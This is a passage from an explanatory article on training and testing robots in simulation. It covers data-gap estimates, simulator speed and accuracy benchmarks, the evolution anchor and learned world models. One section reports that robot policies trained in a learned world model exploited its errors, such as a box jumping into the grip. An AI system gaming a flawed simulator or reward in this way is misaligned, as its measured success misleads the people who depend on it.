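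The grip drove the nail in simulation, so more accurate contact forces might not have changed it. The simulator's accuracy would matter if the grip worked only because of an error in the simulated friction. Nobody can tell from this study whether it did, because neither policy was run on a real hand.

### Goldberg's 100,000 years

In the *Science Robotics* editorial *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) accepts that simulation works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips. But Goldberg considers it "notoriously unreliable" for handling objects, because the result depends on small deformations and on friction that varies with microscopic details of the surface. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

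If simulators can't supply the practice, it has to come from real robots, and Goldberg estimates how much is missing as follows:

1. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model.
2. The largest set of robot data reported so far contains about one year of recordings, which many robots and operators collected in less than a year.
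3. At that rate, robots would need about 100,000 years to match the language model's data.

Data collection could speed up, contrary to the assumption in step 3. Ambi Robotics, a company that Goldberg co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years from machines that sort packages. If robots collected one year of data this year and doubled that amount each year, the total would pass 100,000 years in the 17th year. Hiring more operators could shorten this further. A hundred thousand years is 876 million hours, which would cost about $17.5 billion in wages at $20 an hour, not counting the cost of the robots. The largest technology companies spend more than that on data centres each year.

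Step 1 depends on the model chosen. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need about 1,700 years to read GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens. GPT-3 is an old model that learned only from text, but by this measure the gap between its data and the robot data is about 60 times smaller.

The comparison also treats an hour of reading as equal to an hour of robot practice, but nobody knows how much reading is equivalent to an hour of practice. A robot records camera images and joint positions many times a second, though much of this data is repetitive. Robots may not need to start from nothing, as GPT-6 Astra's training on video suggests.

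The lack of variety in the data is a bigger problem than the number of years. Ambi's machines have sorted more than 100 million packages, but that experience teaches them little about folding laundry. Goldberg recognises this and doesn't treat 100,000 years as a forecast. The editorial proposes that companies combine learning with conventional engineering so that robots can do narrow tasks now, then use the data from that work to teach them related tasks. Ambi already does this, though its package sorters still need help from people a few times an hour. Goldberg has a commercial interest in the approach, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

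The calculation also leaves out simulated practice. OpenAI's robot hand had about 13,000 years of simulated practice for a single family of tasks. Goldberg's two arguments therefore depend on each other. If simulated practice is nearly as good as real practice, the data gap hardly matters, so his case depends on how much simulation can teach a robot about handling objects.

### What simulated practice adds to real practice

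Published success rates are a poor guide to how well simulation serves robots that handle objects. Abuelsamen found that 54 of the 113 robot-hand projects trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, but that their results are rarely comparable. One project counts a grasp as successful if the hand holds the object 10 centimetres above the table for 20 seconds, while another requires half a second in simulation. A ranking of the highest recent rates would therefore mostly reflect differences in how projects define success. Only 70 of the 113 papers give the number of trials behind a reported rate.

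Projects have shifted from training in simulation toward learning from human demonstrations. In 2023, 13 of the projects trained in simulation and 4 learned from demonstrations. In 2025, 22 of 34 learned from demonstrations, as did 8 of the 13 in the survey from 2026. This fits Goldberg's view but isn't strong evidence for it, because better equipment for recording demonstrations and better methods for learning from them could also have caused the shift.

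A controlled experiment from Russ Tedrake's group at MIT gives a clearer answer for one task. In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (Wei, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm used two cameras to push a T-shaped block across a table into a target position. A person steered the real arm to record 10, 50 or 150 demonstrations, and a planning program produced 500 or 2,000 more in simulation. The policies learned by imitating a mixture of the two, without trial and error.

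| Real demonstrations | Successes with real data only | Successes with the best mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 50 | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 150 | 20 of 20 | no improvement |

Adding simulated demonstrations to 10 real ones multiplied the success rate by seven. Wei and colleagues estimate that similar gains without simulated data would have taken several times as many real demonstrations. But performance fell sharply when training used no real data.

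The researchers then replaced the real world with a second, more detailed simulator, so that they could control exactly how the two simulators differed and test each policy 200 times. Adding simulated demonstrations helped less and less, and only more data from the second simulator raised the best performance the policy could reach. Doubling the simulated set reduced the error in the policy's chosen actions by about 18%, while doubling the second simulator's data, which stood in for real data, reduced it by about 33%. Adding simulated demonstrations may still be the better choice despite the smaller gain, because they need no operator.

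The same set-up allowed a direct test of accuracy. When the researchers gave both simulators the same physics and changed nothing else, the policy did 15.5% better. Making the pictures identical helped when the physics matched, but made the policy slightly worse when it didn't. With different physics, the same push had different effects in each simulator, and the policy had been using the difference in appearance to tell them apart. Adding a simple label naming the simulator restored the lost performance.

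These results weaken Goldberg's claim in one respect, because a simulator with imperfect contact physics can still make a small amount of real data much more useful. Robots may therefore need far fewer than 100,000 years of recordings. But the results also support Goldberg's diagnosis, since better physics improved the policy, and simulated data helped only up to a limit that only data from the target world could raise.

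The task was also easy by Goldberg's standard. A robot pushing a block has no grip to lose, and if the block goes a few millimetres too far, the robot can push it back. Wei and colleagues suggest that physical accuracy may matter less when a robot holds an object firmly, but they didn't test that. A glass of water that slips while being lifted is harder to handle, because the robot has only a moment to tighten its grip.

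## What does realistic simulation cost in computing power?

Better physics helped the block-pushing robot, but it also takes longer to compute, which slows training. The total simulation time is the number of practice steps multiplied by the time each one takes. Ten billion steps take 2.8 hours on a simulator that computes a million steps a second, and about three years on one that computes 100 a second. Ten billion is a realistic number, since the record-setting Atari version of MuZero used twice as many frames.

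The learning algorithm also needs computing time to update the policy, so the total is closer to

$$T = N\,(t_{\text{sim}} + t_{\text{learn}}),$$

where $N$ is the number of steps and the two $t$'s are the computing times per step. A faster simulator reduces only $t_{\text{sim}}$. In MuJoCo Playground, a simulator for training robots, Abuelsamen notes that updating the policy takes most of the time and physics only a few percent. Even an infinitely fast physics engine would hardly shorten training there. An algorithm that needs fewer steps saves on both terms.

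### Why detail is expensive

Programs that simulate fluids or soft materials often divide space into a grid of small cells and compute what happens in each cell at every time step. Halving the spacing doubles the number of cells along each of the three directions, so the grid has eight times as many cells. The time step usually has to halve as well, because many methods fail if a disturbance can cross more than one cell in a single step. Together, these changes multiply the work by about $2^3 \times 2 = 16$. Halving the spacing three times multiplies it by about 4,096, so a 2.8-hour run would take nearly 16 months. Engineers can avoid some of the extra work by using small cells only where they matter, or by using methods that tolerate longer time steps.

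Rigid objects don't need a grid, and the computing power they take to simulate depends heavily on how many things touch. *GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured the speed of seven simulators on the same graphics card, without rendering images, in two scenes: a robot arm making random movements and a stack of 27 cubes falling to the floor. The table gives the total steps per second when each simulator ran as many copies of the scene as it could.

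| Simulator | Robot arm | 27 falling cubes | Error in a real collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 11,124,000 | 22,340 | 4.8 cm |
| MuJoCo Warp | 3,541,000 | 166,000 | 4.2 cm |
| MJX | 1,905,000 | 5,340 | 4.0 cm |
| Isaac Lab | 1,851,000 | 471,890 | 5.4 cm |
| ManiSkill | 149,000 | 73,750 | 2.5 cm |
| MuJoCo Playground | 135,000 | about 30 | 3.4 cm |
| Madrona | not supported | 481,080 | 211.6 cm |

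Genesis ran the arm about 500 times faster than the cubes, while ManiSkill ran the arm only twice as fast as the cubes. Isaac Lab would need about six hours to run ten billion steps of the cube scene, and MuJoCo Playground would need more than ten years.

The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which a steel ball rolled down a slope into a stack of 27 wooden cubes, each two centimetres wide. Zhang and colleagues ran it 16 times in reality and 16 times in each simulator, then paired up the final positions and averaged the distances between them. Speed and accuracy traded off only loosely. Madrona was the fastest with cubes and by far the least accurate, because its simulated friction didn't stop them sliding. But ManiSkill had the smallest error and was faster with cubes than three of the less accurate simulators. It uses the same physics engine as Isaac Lab, whose error was twice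 as large, so the settings may matter as much as the engine.

Differences of a centimetre or two mean little here, though, because copies of the collision that started out identical in Isaac Lab ended up 4.2 centimetres apart on average. A graphics card may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding slightly, and a collision among 27 cubes magnifies the change.

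### Soft materials and images

*CRESSim-Neo* (2026) describes a simulator for surgical robots that uses a fast, approximate method for soft tissue and fluids. On one graphics card, it computed 2.03 million steps a second for a rigid pole balancing on a cart, but 8,860 for pushing a soft object. At those speeds, ten billion steps would take 82 minutes for the pole and 13 days for the soft object. Unlike in MuJoCo Playground, training in most of the heavier scenes ran at nearly the same speed as simulation alone, so a faster simulator would directly shorten training.

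Running many copies side by side also helps less with complicated materials. *Alloy* (2026) reports that running 64 copies of a scene instead of one increased the simulated time a graphics card produced each second about 39-fold for a robot arm, 20-fold for a cotton sheet on a table and 13-fold for pouring a glass of liquid.

Simulating cameras adds computation, because the simulator has to draw what each robot would see. According to *Isaac Lab* (2025), which describes NVIDIA's simulator of that name, drawing usually takes more computation than the physics. Without images, eight graphics cards ran training at over 900,000 steps a second for a robot hand grasping objects and over 1.6 million for an arm opening a drawer. With the most realistic cameras, one card ran out of memory above 48 robots, but it could handle several thousand with a simpler way of drawing.

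Realistic images now take much less computing power to produce, however. *GS-Playground* (2026) builds scenes from photographs, representing them as millions of small coloured blobs, and discards about 70% of the blobs in static scenes with little visible loss. It can draw 2,048 scenes at once, producing 10,000 images a second in total. That is still only about five images per scene per second, and producing ten billion images would take nearly 12 days. Learned world models don't draw scenes this way, but they have to run a large neural network instead.

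### What headline speeds leave out

The Decoder's *"Genesis" speeds up AI robot training with simulations 430,000x faster than reality* reported that Genesis could run simple simulations at 43 million frames a second, which its developers had measured with a robot arm in a static scene. Zhang and colleagues measured about a quarter of that speed with a moving arm, on a different graphics card, and a two-thousandth of it with falling cubes.

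Such figures are also totals over thousands of copies, so they don't show how fast one complicated scene will run. *GS-Playground* reports a test with 50 humanoid robots in a single scene, where MuJoCo Warp ran at 1.71 steps a second on a graphics card and the developers' own physics engine ran at 1,015 on an ordinary processor. The developers chose a test that suits their engine, but it shows that a graphics card's speed comes mostly from running many separate scenes at once. An agent that has to practise in a crowd can't take full advantage of that.

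Abuelsamen adds that four of the best-known speed figures for robot simulators cover different work. Isaac Gym's includes physics, observations and rewards. Isaac Lab's also includes the time spent learning. ManiSkill's includes images but leaves out rewards, and the figure for Orbit, Isaac Lab's predecessor, covers only physics. Almost nobody reports everything needed to compare two speeds: the graphics card, the number of copies of the simulation, the length of each time step, how many rounds of calculation the engine spends on contacts, and whether the speed includes rendering images and learning.

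Even so, simulation now takes much less computing power. An early version of OpenAI's block-turning experiment took 30 hours on 6,144 processor cores and eight graphics cards. Isaac Gym later reproduced it in under an hour on one card.

### Fast and rough, or slow and precise?

The developers of PufferLib, an open-source set of tools for reinforcement learning, favour fast, roughly accurate simulators over slow, precise ones. Their published case is mainly about speed. *PufferLib 2.0* (Suarez, 2025) argues that most training environments are 10 to 100 times too slow to keep up with a well-written learning program, so expensive graphics cards sit idle most of the time. Slow training also slows research, because a fair comparison between two algorithms can take hundreds or thousands of runs.

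Suarez's solution is to write small, simple worlds in the programming language C. Twelve of them run at over a million steps a second on one processor core, while the standard Atari version of *Breakout* runs at about 1,200. PufferAI calculates that simulating a billion steps at a million steps a second still takes about 15 minutes. PufferLib cuts the wait to about ten seconds by simulating one batch of worlds while the policy chooses actions for another. The largest run so far took 640 billion steps in a little over three days on six gaming graphics cards. Suarez equates this to about 12,000 years of play, close to the total for OpenAI's robot hand.

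Much of the slowness of older simulators therefore comes from inefficient software, which engineers can fix without giving up any realism. But some of PufferLib's speed comes from leaving things out. Agents in its largest game receive a list of what is nearby instead of a picture, which Suarez says is a thousand times faster.

But these worlds are games, so their designers can simplify the rules without introducing errors, while a robot's simulator has to match a real machine. Truong and colleagues' navigation results support favoring speed, since the policies trained in the simpler simulator did better in the real lobby. The ANYmal results support favoring accuracy, because the robot fell over until its simulator modeled the motors correctly, and more practice with the inaccurate model would probably not have helped.

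A simulator can also be too crude to train a competitive policy. *GS-Playground* trained a simulated four-legged robot in Isaac Lab, computing the physics once per action instead of the usual four times. Training ran faster, but the policy never reached a competitive score. The paper's own engine did about as well with one calculation per action as Isaac Lab did with four, so a better calculation method can sometimes give both speed and accuracy.

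### Shrinking a world without the agent noticing

A simulator can save computation by leaving out whatever makes no difference to the agent. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) work out in *AI in a vat* how much a simulator can leave out without changing anything the agent could observe. The title refers to a thought experiment in which a brain in a vat can't tell that it has no body, because a computer feeds it the right signals.

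An agent likewise knows the world only through its actions $a$ and what it observes in response, $y$. Everything it could ever discover is contained in the probabilities

$$p(y_0,\dots,y_t \mid a_0,\dots,a_t).$$

Rosas and colleagues call these the agent's interface. No agent, however intelligent, can tell apart two simulators with the same interface, so a designer can choose the one that needs less computing power.

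One way to find a cheaper one is to merge states that behave alike. States $s$ and $s'$ can merge if, for every action $a$, they give the same probabilities for what the agent observes next and for which group of merged states the world moves to:

$$p(y \mid s,a) = p(y \mid s',a), \qquad p(C \mid s,a) = p(C \mid s',a) \quad\text{for every } y \text{ and every group } C.$$

Suppose a robot faces a door that is either open or closed, and a building across town has 20 lamps, each on or off. This world has $2 \times 2^{20}$ states, or about two million. If the lamps never affect the door or anything the robot senses, a simulator for the robot needs only two states, door open and door closed.

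Merging doesn't always produce the smallest possible model. Rosas and colleagues show that a designer can sometimes shrink it further by letting the probabilities of hidden states be negative, while the probabilities of what the agent observes stay ordinary. But nobody can then follow what is happening inside the simulated world. That is a problem for testing AI agents before release, which is the paper's subject, because a tester who finds an agent causing harm will want to trace how it happened. The paper also describes models that make this tracing easier, or that show what an agent could learn, but they may need more memory.

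The savings are smaller than those from Grimm and colleagues' value equivalence, which allows a simulator to be wrong about anything that doesn't matter for a particular set of policies and scores. Rosas and colleagues require it to be right for every agent with the same sensors and actions. Their results also concern how much the simulator has to remember, not how long it takes to run. And a designer has to know how states behave before merging them, which is easy for lamps across town but not for a sponge, where any detail of the surface might slightly change how it slips.

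### The price of real trials

A slow simulator may still be cheap compared with a robot. Real trials are especially expensive for testing, because it takes many of them to measure a success rate precisely. If a policy's true success rate is $p$, the measured rate after $n$ independent trials will usually fall within

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

of it, where "usually" means 95% of the time. For a policy that succeeds half the time, 20 trials leave a margin of about 22 percentage points, and 5,000 trials leave 1.4.

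This calculation changed the mind of the roboticist Eric Jang, who had thought that robotics research should deal with the messiness of the real world. A researcher can buy a Rubik's cube for a real robot, but modelling how the cube moves in simulation can take weeks. Jang's team spent three years on a project that mostly avoided simulation, and it succeeded. But once a robot can attempt hundreds of tasks, most improvements are small, and each takes thousands of trials to detect. By 2021 Jang had concluded that anyone working on general-purpose robots needs a way to test them without running the physical robots.

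Comparing two similar policies takes more than 5,000 trials, because both measurements have a margin of error. To reliably detect a difference of one percentage point, a laboratory would need at least 19,000 trials of each policy.

Genesis AI, which develops Genesis, makes a similar argument in *The Role of Simulation in Scalable Robotics*. GMagazine reports that a typical test there covers hundreds of tasks with hundreds of attempts each. The test would take one robot and one operator more than 200 hours, while the simulator finishes it in under half an hour. The simulator could run 400 times slower and still finish before the robot.

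Extra trials reduce only the random part of the error, though. If a simulator makes cups too easy to grip, even a million trials will give a precise estimate of the success rate that is too high. GMagazine also reports that Genesis AI chose to use its simulator for testing before generating training data with it. If a policy is trained and tested in the same simulator, a higher score may only mean that the policy has adapted to that simulator's physics.

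### A world rich enough to evolve intelligence

The most expensive simulation that people have seriously tried to price is one in which intelligence could evolve from scratch. In an influential report on when AI might match human abilities, often called the biological anchors report, Ajeya Cotra uses evolution to estimate an upper limit on the computation needed. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the calculation:

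1. Animals have had neurons for roughly a billion years, or about $10^{16}$ seconds.
2. At any moment, about $10^{21}$ of our ancestors and their contemporaries were alive. Most of them were tiny, so Cotra gives each the brain of a nematode worm, which performs about $10^4$ operations a second.
3. Multiplying the three numbers gives $10^{41}$ operations.

Sempere objects that this counts only the brains, not the world they lived in. A neuron's activity depends on what the animal senses, so rerunning evolution also requires simulating the animals' surroundings, just as a Go program has to keep track of the board. Sempere doesn't know how detailed those surroundings would have to be, and considers possibilities from the video game *Minecraft* to a whole planet with a realistic atmosphere.

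*Minecraft* takes about $5 \times 10^{11}$ operations a second, so running one copy for a billion years would add about $5 \times 10^{27}$ operations, a negligible part of the total. But one copy couldn't hold $10^{21}$ worms, so the computation per animal matters more, and Cotra's figure for a worm's brain is very low. A processor core performs about ten billion operations a second, so one of PufferLib's simplest games, at a million steps a second, uses about 10,000 operations per step. If simulating each worm's surroundings took as much computation as running such a game at ten steps a second, the environment would take ten times as much computation as the brains. Simulating soft soil and flowing water would take far more.

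*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* began as an attempt to estimate the computing power needed to simulate the environment, which proved difficult. It collects estimates that range from $10^{45}$ operations, based on thermodynamics, to $10^{60}$ for simulating every molecule on Earth. It favours the thermodynamic figure, which is 10,000 times Cotra's total, as an upper limit.

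A simulation would need less computing power if it left out whatever the animals can't detect. But Rosas and colleagues' method assumes a fixed set of senses, and evolution keeps producing new ones. If a simulation leaves out light because no animal can see yet, eyes can't evolve in it.

Cotra's report says that $10^{41}$ could be too low, and that anyone who accepts the evolution hypothesis should put substantial weight on a higher figure, although Cotra disagrees with the hypothesis. It also gives reasons why engineers could do better than nature. For example, populations were probably far larger than necessary, because their size depended on the food supply and not on the need to save computation. The estimate gets only 10% of the weight in Cotra's final forecast, so even a large error would change it little. The estimate matters more to people like Sempere, who find evolution the most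 convincing of Cotra's comparisons.

Jennifer Lin's *A review of the Bio Anchors report* (2022) raises a different objection to the upper limit. Anyone rerunning evolution on a computer must first specify the range of possible brain designs to search. Lin argues that nobody knows how to specify a range that includes a design capable of general intelligence and is also small enough to search efficiently. A commenter on the review thought the chance of this being a real obstacle was 5% at most, and described the disagreement as one of intuitions. If Lin is right, the limit would be unreliable even if a perfect environment took no computing power to simulate.

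## Can simulators learned from data replace hand-built ones?

Hand-built simulators model towels, liquids and cluttered kitchens poorly. A learned world model uses patterns learned from recordings, rather than hand-written physics, to predict what follows an action. It may do better in these cases, provided the recordings show how such things behave.

### How a learned world model works

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, describe an agent called Dreamer 4 that learned to play *Minecraft* without practising in the game. It started from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, with every mouse movement and key press. The hardest goal was to dig up a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. Training went as follows:

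1. One network learns to compress each frame of video into a much smaller set of numbers, $z$, and to redraw the frame from them.
2. A second network, the dynamics model, learns to predict the next compressed frame from the earlier frames and the player's actions.
3. Extra outputs on the dynamics model learn to predict what a person would do next and whether it would earn a reward. The first of these predictions is already a policy, which imitates the people in the recordings.
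4. The policy then practises inside the model. Starting from a moment in a recording, it chooses an action, the dynamics model predicts the next frame, and the prediction goes back in as if it were real. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to earn more of the predicted reward.

With $a$ for actions, each step of the practice draws a new frame from

$$\hat z_{t+1} \sim p(z_{t+1} \mid z_0,\dots,z_t,\,a_0,\dots,a_t)$$

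and then treats $\hat z_{t+1}$ as part of the past.

The same action can have several outcomes, and a network that predicted their average would produce a blur. Dreamer 4 avoids this by learning to remove noise. During training, the program mixes each compressed frame with random noise $\varepsilon$,

$$\tilde z = (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon + \tau z,$$

where $\tau$ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the clean frame), and the network learns to recover $z$. To generate a frame, it starts from pure noise and cleans it up in stages, and different noise can lead to different futures. Such models typically need 64 stages or more. Hafner and colleagues trained theirs to take larger steps, so that it needs only four.

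The model's predictions are fed back in as input, so errors can compound. The researchers add a little noise to the past frames, which makes the model less sensitive to its own small mistakes. They also penalise the policy for straying far from the policy that imitates people. The penalty probably helps for the same reason MuZero's search did, since a learned model is most accurate for behaviour similar to the recordings it learned from.

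Dreamer 4 then played 1,000 hour-long games in the real *Minecraft*. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. No earlier agent had found a diamond without playing the game during training. Its predecessor, DreamerV3, also found diamonds, but it practised in the game itself for up to 100 million steps, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023).

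In a direct test of Dreamer 4's model, a person tried 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14. The best earlier model allowed five, and after the player placed a few blocks, it tended to add large structures that nobody had built. Dreamer 4's model uses only the last 9.6 seconds of play, though, so it can't reliably keep track of anything out of view for longer.

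On one H100, a data-centre graphics card, the model produces 21 frames a second, just above the game's own 20. At that speed, ten billion steps would take one card about 15 years, nearly 50,000 times as long as in a hand-built simulator that computes a million steps a second. Running many scenes together would probably narrow that gap, but closing it is hard. Learned models therefore suit algorithms that need few steps, or tasks that nobody can simulate any other way.

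### Predicting pictures or predicting features

Dreamer 4 predicts compressed frames, but the compression has to keep enough detail to redraw the picture. Yann LeCun considers this a mistake. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he argues that language models work because the number of possible next words is limited, so a network can give each one a probability. Nobody knows how to do that for every possible next frame of a video. Many details of the frame also depend on things the camera never recorded, so a network cannot predict them.

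LeCun's alternative is to predict only features that are predictable, as physics does. The ideal gas law gives the pressure of a gas from its volume, temperature and quantity, and ignores the position of every molecule. LeCun's design for learning such features is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder $E$ turns each observation $x$ into features, and a predictor $g$ tries to work out the next features from the present ones and the action. In simplified form, training reduces

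$$\big\lVert g\big(E(x_t),a_t\big) - E(x_{t+1}) \big\rVert^2.$$

The features don't need to contain enough detail to redraw the picture. But the encoder could reduce the error to zero by giving every picture the same features, which would make the model useless, so training must prevent this. LeCun also wants several levels of features, with higher levels leaving out more detail and predicting further ahead.

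The argument about probabilities is weaker against a model like Dreamer 4, which generates one possible future at a time and so doesn't have to list them all. The argument about wasted effort is stronger, because computing the texture of every surface takes time and seldom changes what an agent should do. MuZero, whose internal states only had to predict rewards and good moves, shows that abstract prediction can work very well in games.

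But video has practical advantages. Any policy that takes camera images can run inside a video model, whereas a model that predicts features works only with policies that use the same encoder. People can also watch the video and spot errors, such as a box jumping across the room. And video can preserve details that seem irrelevant during training but may matter for a later task, such as a sheen of water on the floor.

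### From invented worlds to real robots

Google DeepMind's Genie 3 creates a world from a written description and lets a person or an agent move through it. Parker-Holder and Fruchter report in *Genie 3* (2025) that the model runs at 24 frames a second, stays consistent for a few minutes, and can redraw a place correctly up to about a minute after it left the screen. The researchers had SIMA, an agent for virtual worlds, pursue goals in Genie 3's worlds by sending movement commands.

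Genie 3 can simulate a wide range of situations, since a sentence is enough to produce a new world or start a rainstorm. Its fidelity is more doubtful. Parker-Holder and Fruchter acknowledge that it can't reproduce real places exactly, has difficulty with interactions between several agents, and limits what an agent can directly do. Hafner and colleagues note that it accepts camera movements and a single general "interact" button, which is far too little for training a robot hand. Genie 3's successor adds sound and, according to *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026), more advanced physics and more natural human movement. Google opened it to subscribers in November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*).

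NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 is meant for robots and vehicles. A single network handles text, images, video, sound and actions, so it can predict a video from a robot's actions or produce the actions itself. After further training on robot recordings, it scored 39.7 on a test of robot control, compared with 28.1 for π0.5, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence. The test measured how well Cosmos 3 works as a policy, not as a simulator. *Cosmos 3* (2026) calls the supply of training data and environments for physical agents "a persistent bottleneck". NVIDIA expects the model to supply extra training data in the near term, and presents generating whole training environments as a long-term use.

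A smaller system, the 3D World Simulator, has already trained policies for real robots. Wang, Chou and colleagues built it for robots with two arms and describe it in *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation*. Five cameras record the scene as a cloud of coloured points. The model groups the points into small cubes, predicts how the cubes' contents change, and turns the result back into points. It can then use these points to draw the view from any camera. The points can also carry readings from touch sensors, which hand-built simulators reproduce poorly.

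The model runs at more than 50 frames a second on an RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card, probably partly because it predicts the next state in one step instead of removing noise over several. Wang and colleagues trained policies purely on data from the model, and their footage shows real arms using those policies to handle cloth, insert a plug and push a T-shaped block. The model covers only a marked-out workspace and assumes that everything outside it stays still or follows simple equations. If a user moves the arms to positions that don't appear in the recordings, the simulated cloth looks wrong.

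World Labs, co-founded by Fei-Fei Li, combines learned and conventional methods. Its *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that records a real task, including the robot, the objects and some demonstrations, and reconstructs it as an interactive simulation. Engineers can then vary the lighting, clutter, physics and starting positions to produce thousands of versions. The company reports that policies trained entirely in these simulations worked directly on several kinds of robot, and that simulated tests predicted which policies would do better on the hardware.

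World Labs says the robots learned with "zero real-world training data", but this applies only to the policy, because the simulator needed recordings of the robot and the task. The company also has a commercial interest in the claim. Still, if a simulator can turn a few recordings into thousands of useful variations, that is a much better use of them than training a policy to imitate them.

### A large model for predictions and a small one for gradients

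Neural networks offer a shortcut that many hand-built simulators don't. An algorithm such as PPO treats the simulator as a black box, trying out actions and noting which did better than expected. With a neural network, the training program can calculate how a small change to the policy would change the predicted future. If $f$ is the world model, $s$ the state, $a$ the action and $\theta$ the policy's parameters, the effect passes from one step to the next as

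$$\frac{ds_{t+1}}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial s}\frac{ds_t}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\frac{da_t}{d\theta}.$$

Following this chain to the rewards shows directly how to improve the policy, so training takes fewer attempts. But the calculation takes a lot of memory and time for a large model. With 1.4 billion parameters, a single stretch of 16 steps took 45.6 gigabytes of memory and 1.5 seconds. Training used 128 such stretches at a time, which would have required 128 H100 cards.

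*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues, 2026) uses a large model to predict each next frame and a small one, which works on a compact summary of each frame, to supply the two derivatives of $f$. The small model's errors can't build up from frame to frame, so it only has to be right about the effect of a slight change over a single step. The same calculation then took 0.059 seconds and 3.6 gigabytes. It was 25 times faster and needed one card instead of 128.

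The researchers trained both models on recordings of real robots, mostly of people steering them around and using them to handle objects without a set goal. They trained the policies inside the models and tested each policy ten times on the real robot.

| Task | Recordings | Both models | PPO in the large model | Small model alone | Imitation of recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm pushes a T-shaped block into position | 4 hours | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | not tested |
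| Four-legged robot pushes a cube into a goal | 12 hours | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Humanoid lifts a box by its handle | 20.9 hours | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Ten trials are too few to distinguish 8 successes from 7, and the 6 for imitation counts attempts that only brought the cube close to the goal. The other differences are large. With the same training method, replacing the large model with the small one reduced successes to zero on every task. Keeping the large model but switching to PPO reduced them almost as much on two of the three tasks, even though PPO trained for at least six times as many steps. So these robots needed both an accurate simulator and an efficient algorithm.

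The policies also exploited errors in the model. In one version of the humanoid's task, the simulated box jumped into the robot's grip as soon as the hand moved into a lifting pose. In another case, the hand pulled the box towards itself from a distance. Amigo and colleagues ran these policies on the real robot, where this didn't work, and added the recordings to the training data. They did this seven times before the final tests.

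### Missed grasps that succeed in the model

In *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether such errors are common. They recorded real robots and human hands picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and opening drawers. In each test, they gave a world model the first image and the full sequence of actions, had it generate a video of what would follow, and compared that video with the recording. In one case, the real gripper closed without catching the fruit, but the generated video showed it lifting the fruit.

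They scored three things from 0 to 100: whether each attempt ended with the right physical result, whether the arm and objects followed the right paths, and whether the area around them looked right. A vision-language model judged the results, for instance by checking whether a towel was hanging on the rack. When people compared pairs of videos, their preferences agreed with the scores about 90% of the time.

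The table shows the results for one robot, the AgiBot G2. The overall score is the average of the three.

| World model | Overall, first 30 seconds | Overall, whole recording | Right result, first 30 seconds | Right result, whole recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.9 | 63.3 | 72.5 | 60.3 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 54.0 | 26.6 | 53.1 | 33.4 |
| DreamDojo | 50.6 | 27.1 | 53.3 | 38.0 |
| Ctrl-World | 49.6 | 30.4 | 51.2 | 38.3 |
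| IRASim | 49.2 | 35.0 | 55.6 | 42.1 |

About 40% of the attempts in the recordings failed. A model that always showed success would therefore get about 60% of the results right, a higher share than four of these five models got right even in the first half-minute. The comparison is rough, because one attempt can involve several checks, but it suggests that these models are far from predicting contact reliably.

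The learned simulators predicted the robot's movement much better than that of the objects it handled. In the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 Nano scored 89.4 for the position of the arm and 45.4 for the position of the object. Every model in the study showed the same pattern. The actions almost determine where the arm goes, while the object's movement depends on whether and how the fingers touch it. Hand-built simulators are better for walking than for handling objects for the same reason, so learning from data has not removed this weakness.

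GE-Sim 2.0 performed best over the full recordings, which last about two minutes. It receives the robot's planned movements as maps drawn onto the image, which may help it track the arm. But it had also trained on data from an earlier AgiBot robot, and its lead was much smaller on a robot from another manufacturer. Several of the researchers work for AgiBot.

*World models hallucinate successful robot grasps* (O'Shei, 2026) attributes the false successes to the training data. People record demonstrations to show a robot how to do a task, so most of them succeed. Suppose the camera can't distinguish a good grasp on a piece of fruit from one that is a few millimetres off, and the fruit comes up with the gripper in 95% of the recordings that look like this. A model that has learned its data perfectly will show the fruit rising 95% of the time, even for a half-trained policy that actually misses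 half of these grasps. Practice in that model will therefore do almost nothing to improve the policy's aim.

Some developers now try to correct for this. Duan and colleagues adapted the models to the AgiBot robot using data that deliberately included failed or clumsy attempts, about one in five. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4's policy to imitate the more successful stretches of play, but trained its dynamics model on an even sample of all the data to avoid what they call "optimistic generations". The models adapted to the AgiBot still made these errors, so adding some failures isn't a complete remedy. The models may also need better cameras or touch sensors to tell a near miss from a grasp.

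WorldOracle doesn't measure how well a policy works after training in these models, and the results of Amigo and colleagues show that a flawed model can still train a useful policy. *Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test* (2026) includes a test closer to practical use, which works out the robot actions that would produce the movements in a generated video and then tries them in the real world. For most models, almost none of the attempts succeeded, while the best model succeeded about 41% of the time.

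### Does practice in a learned model add anything new?

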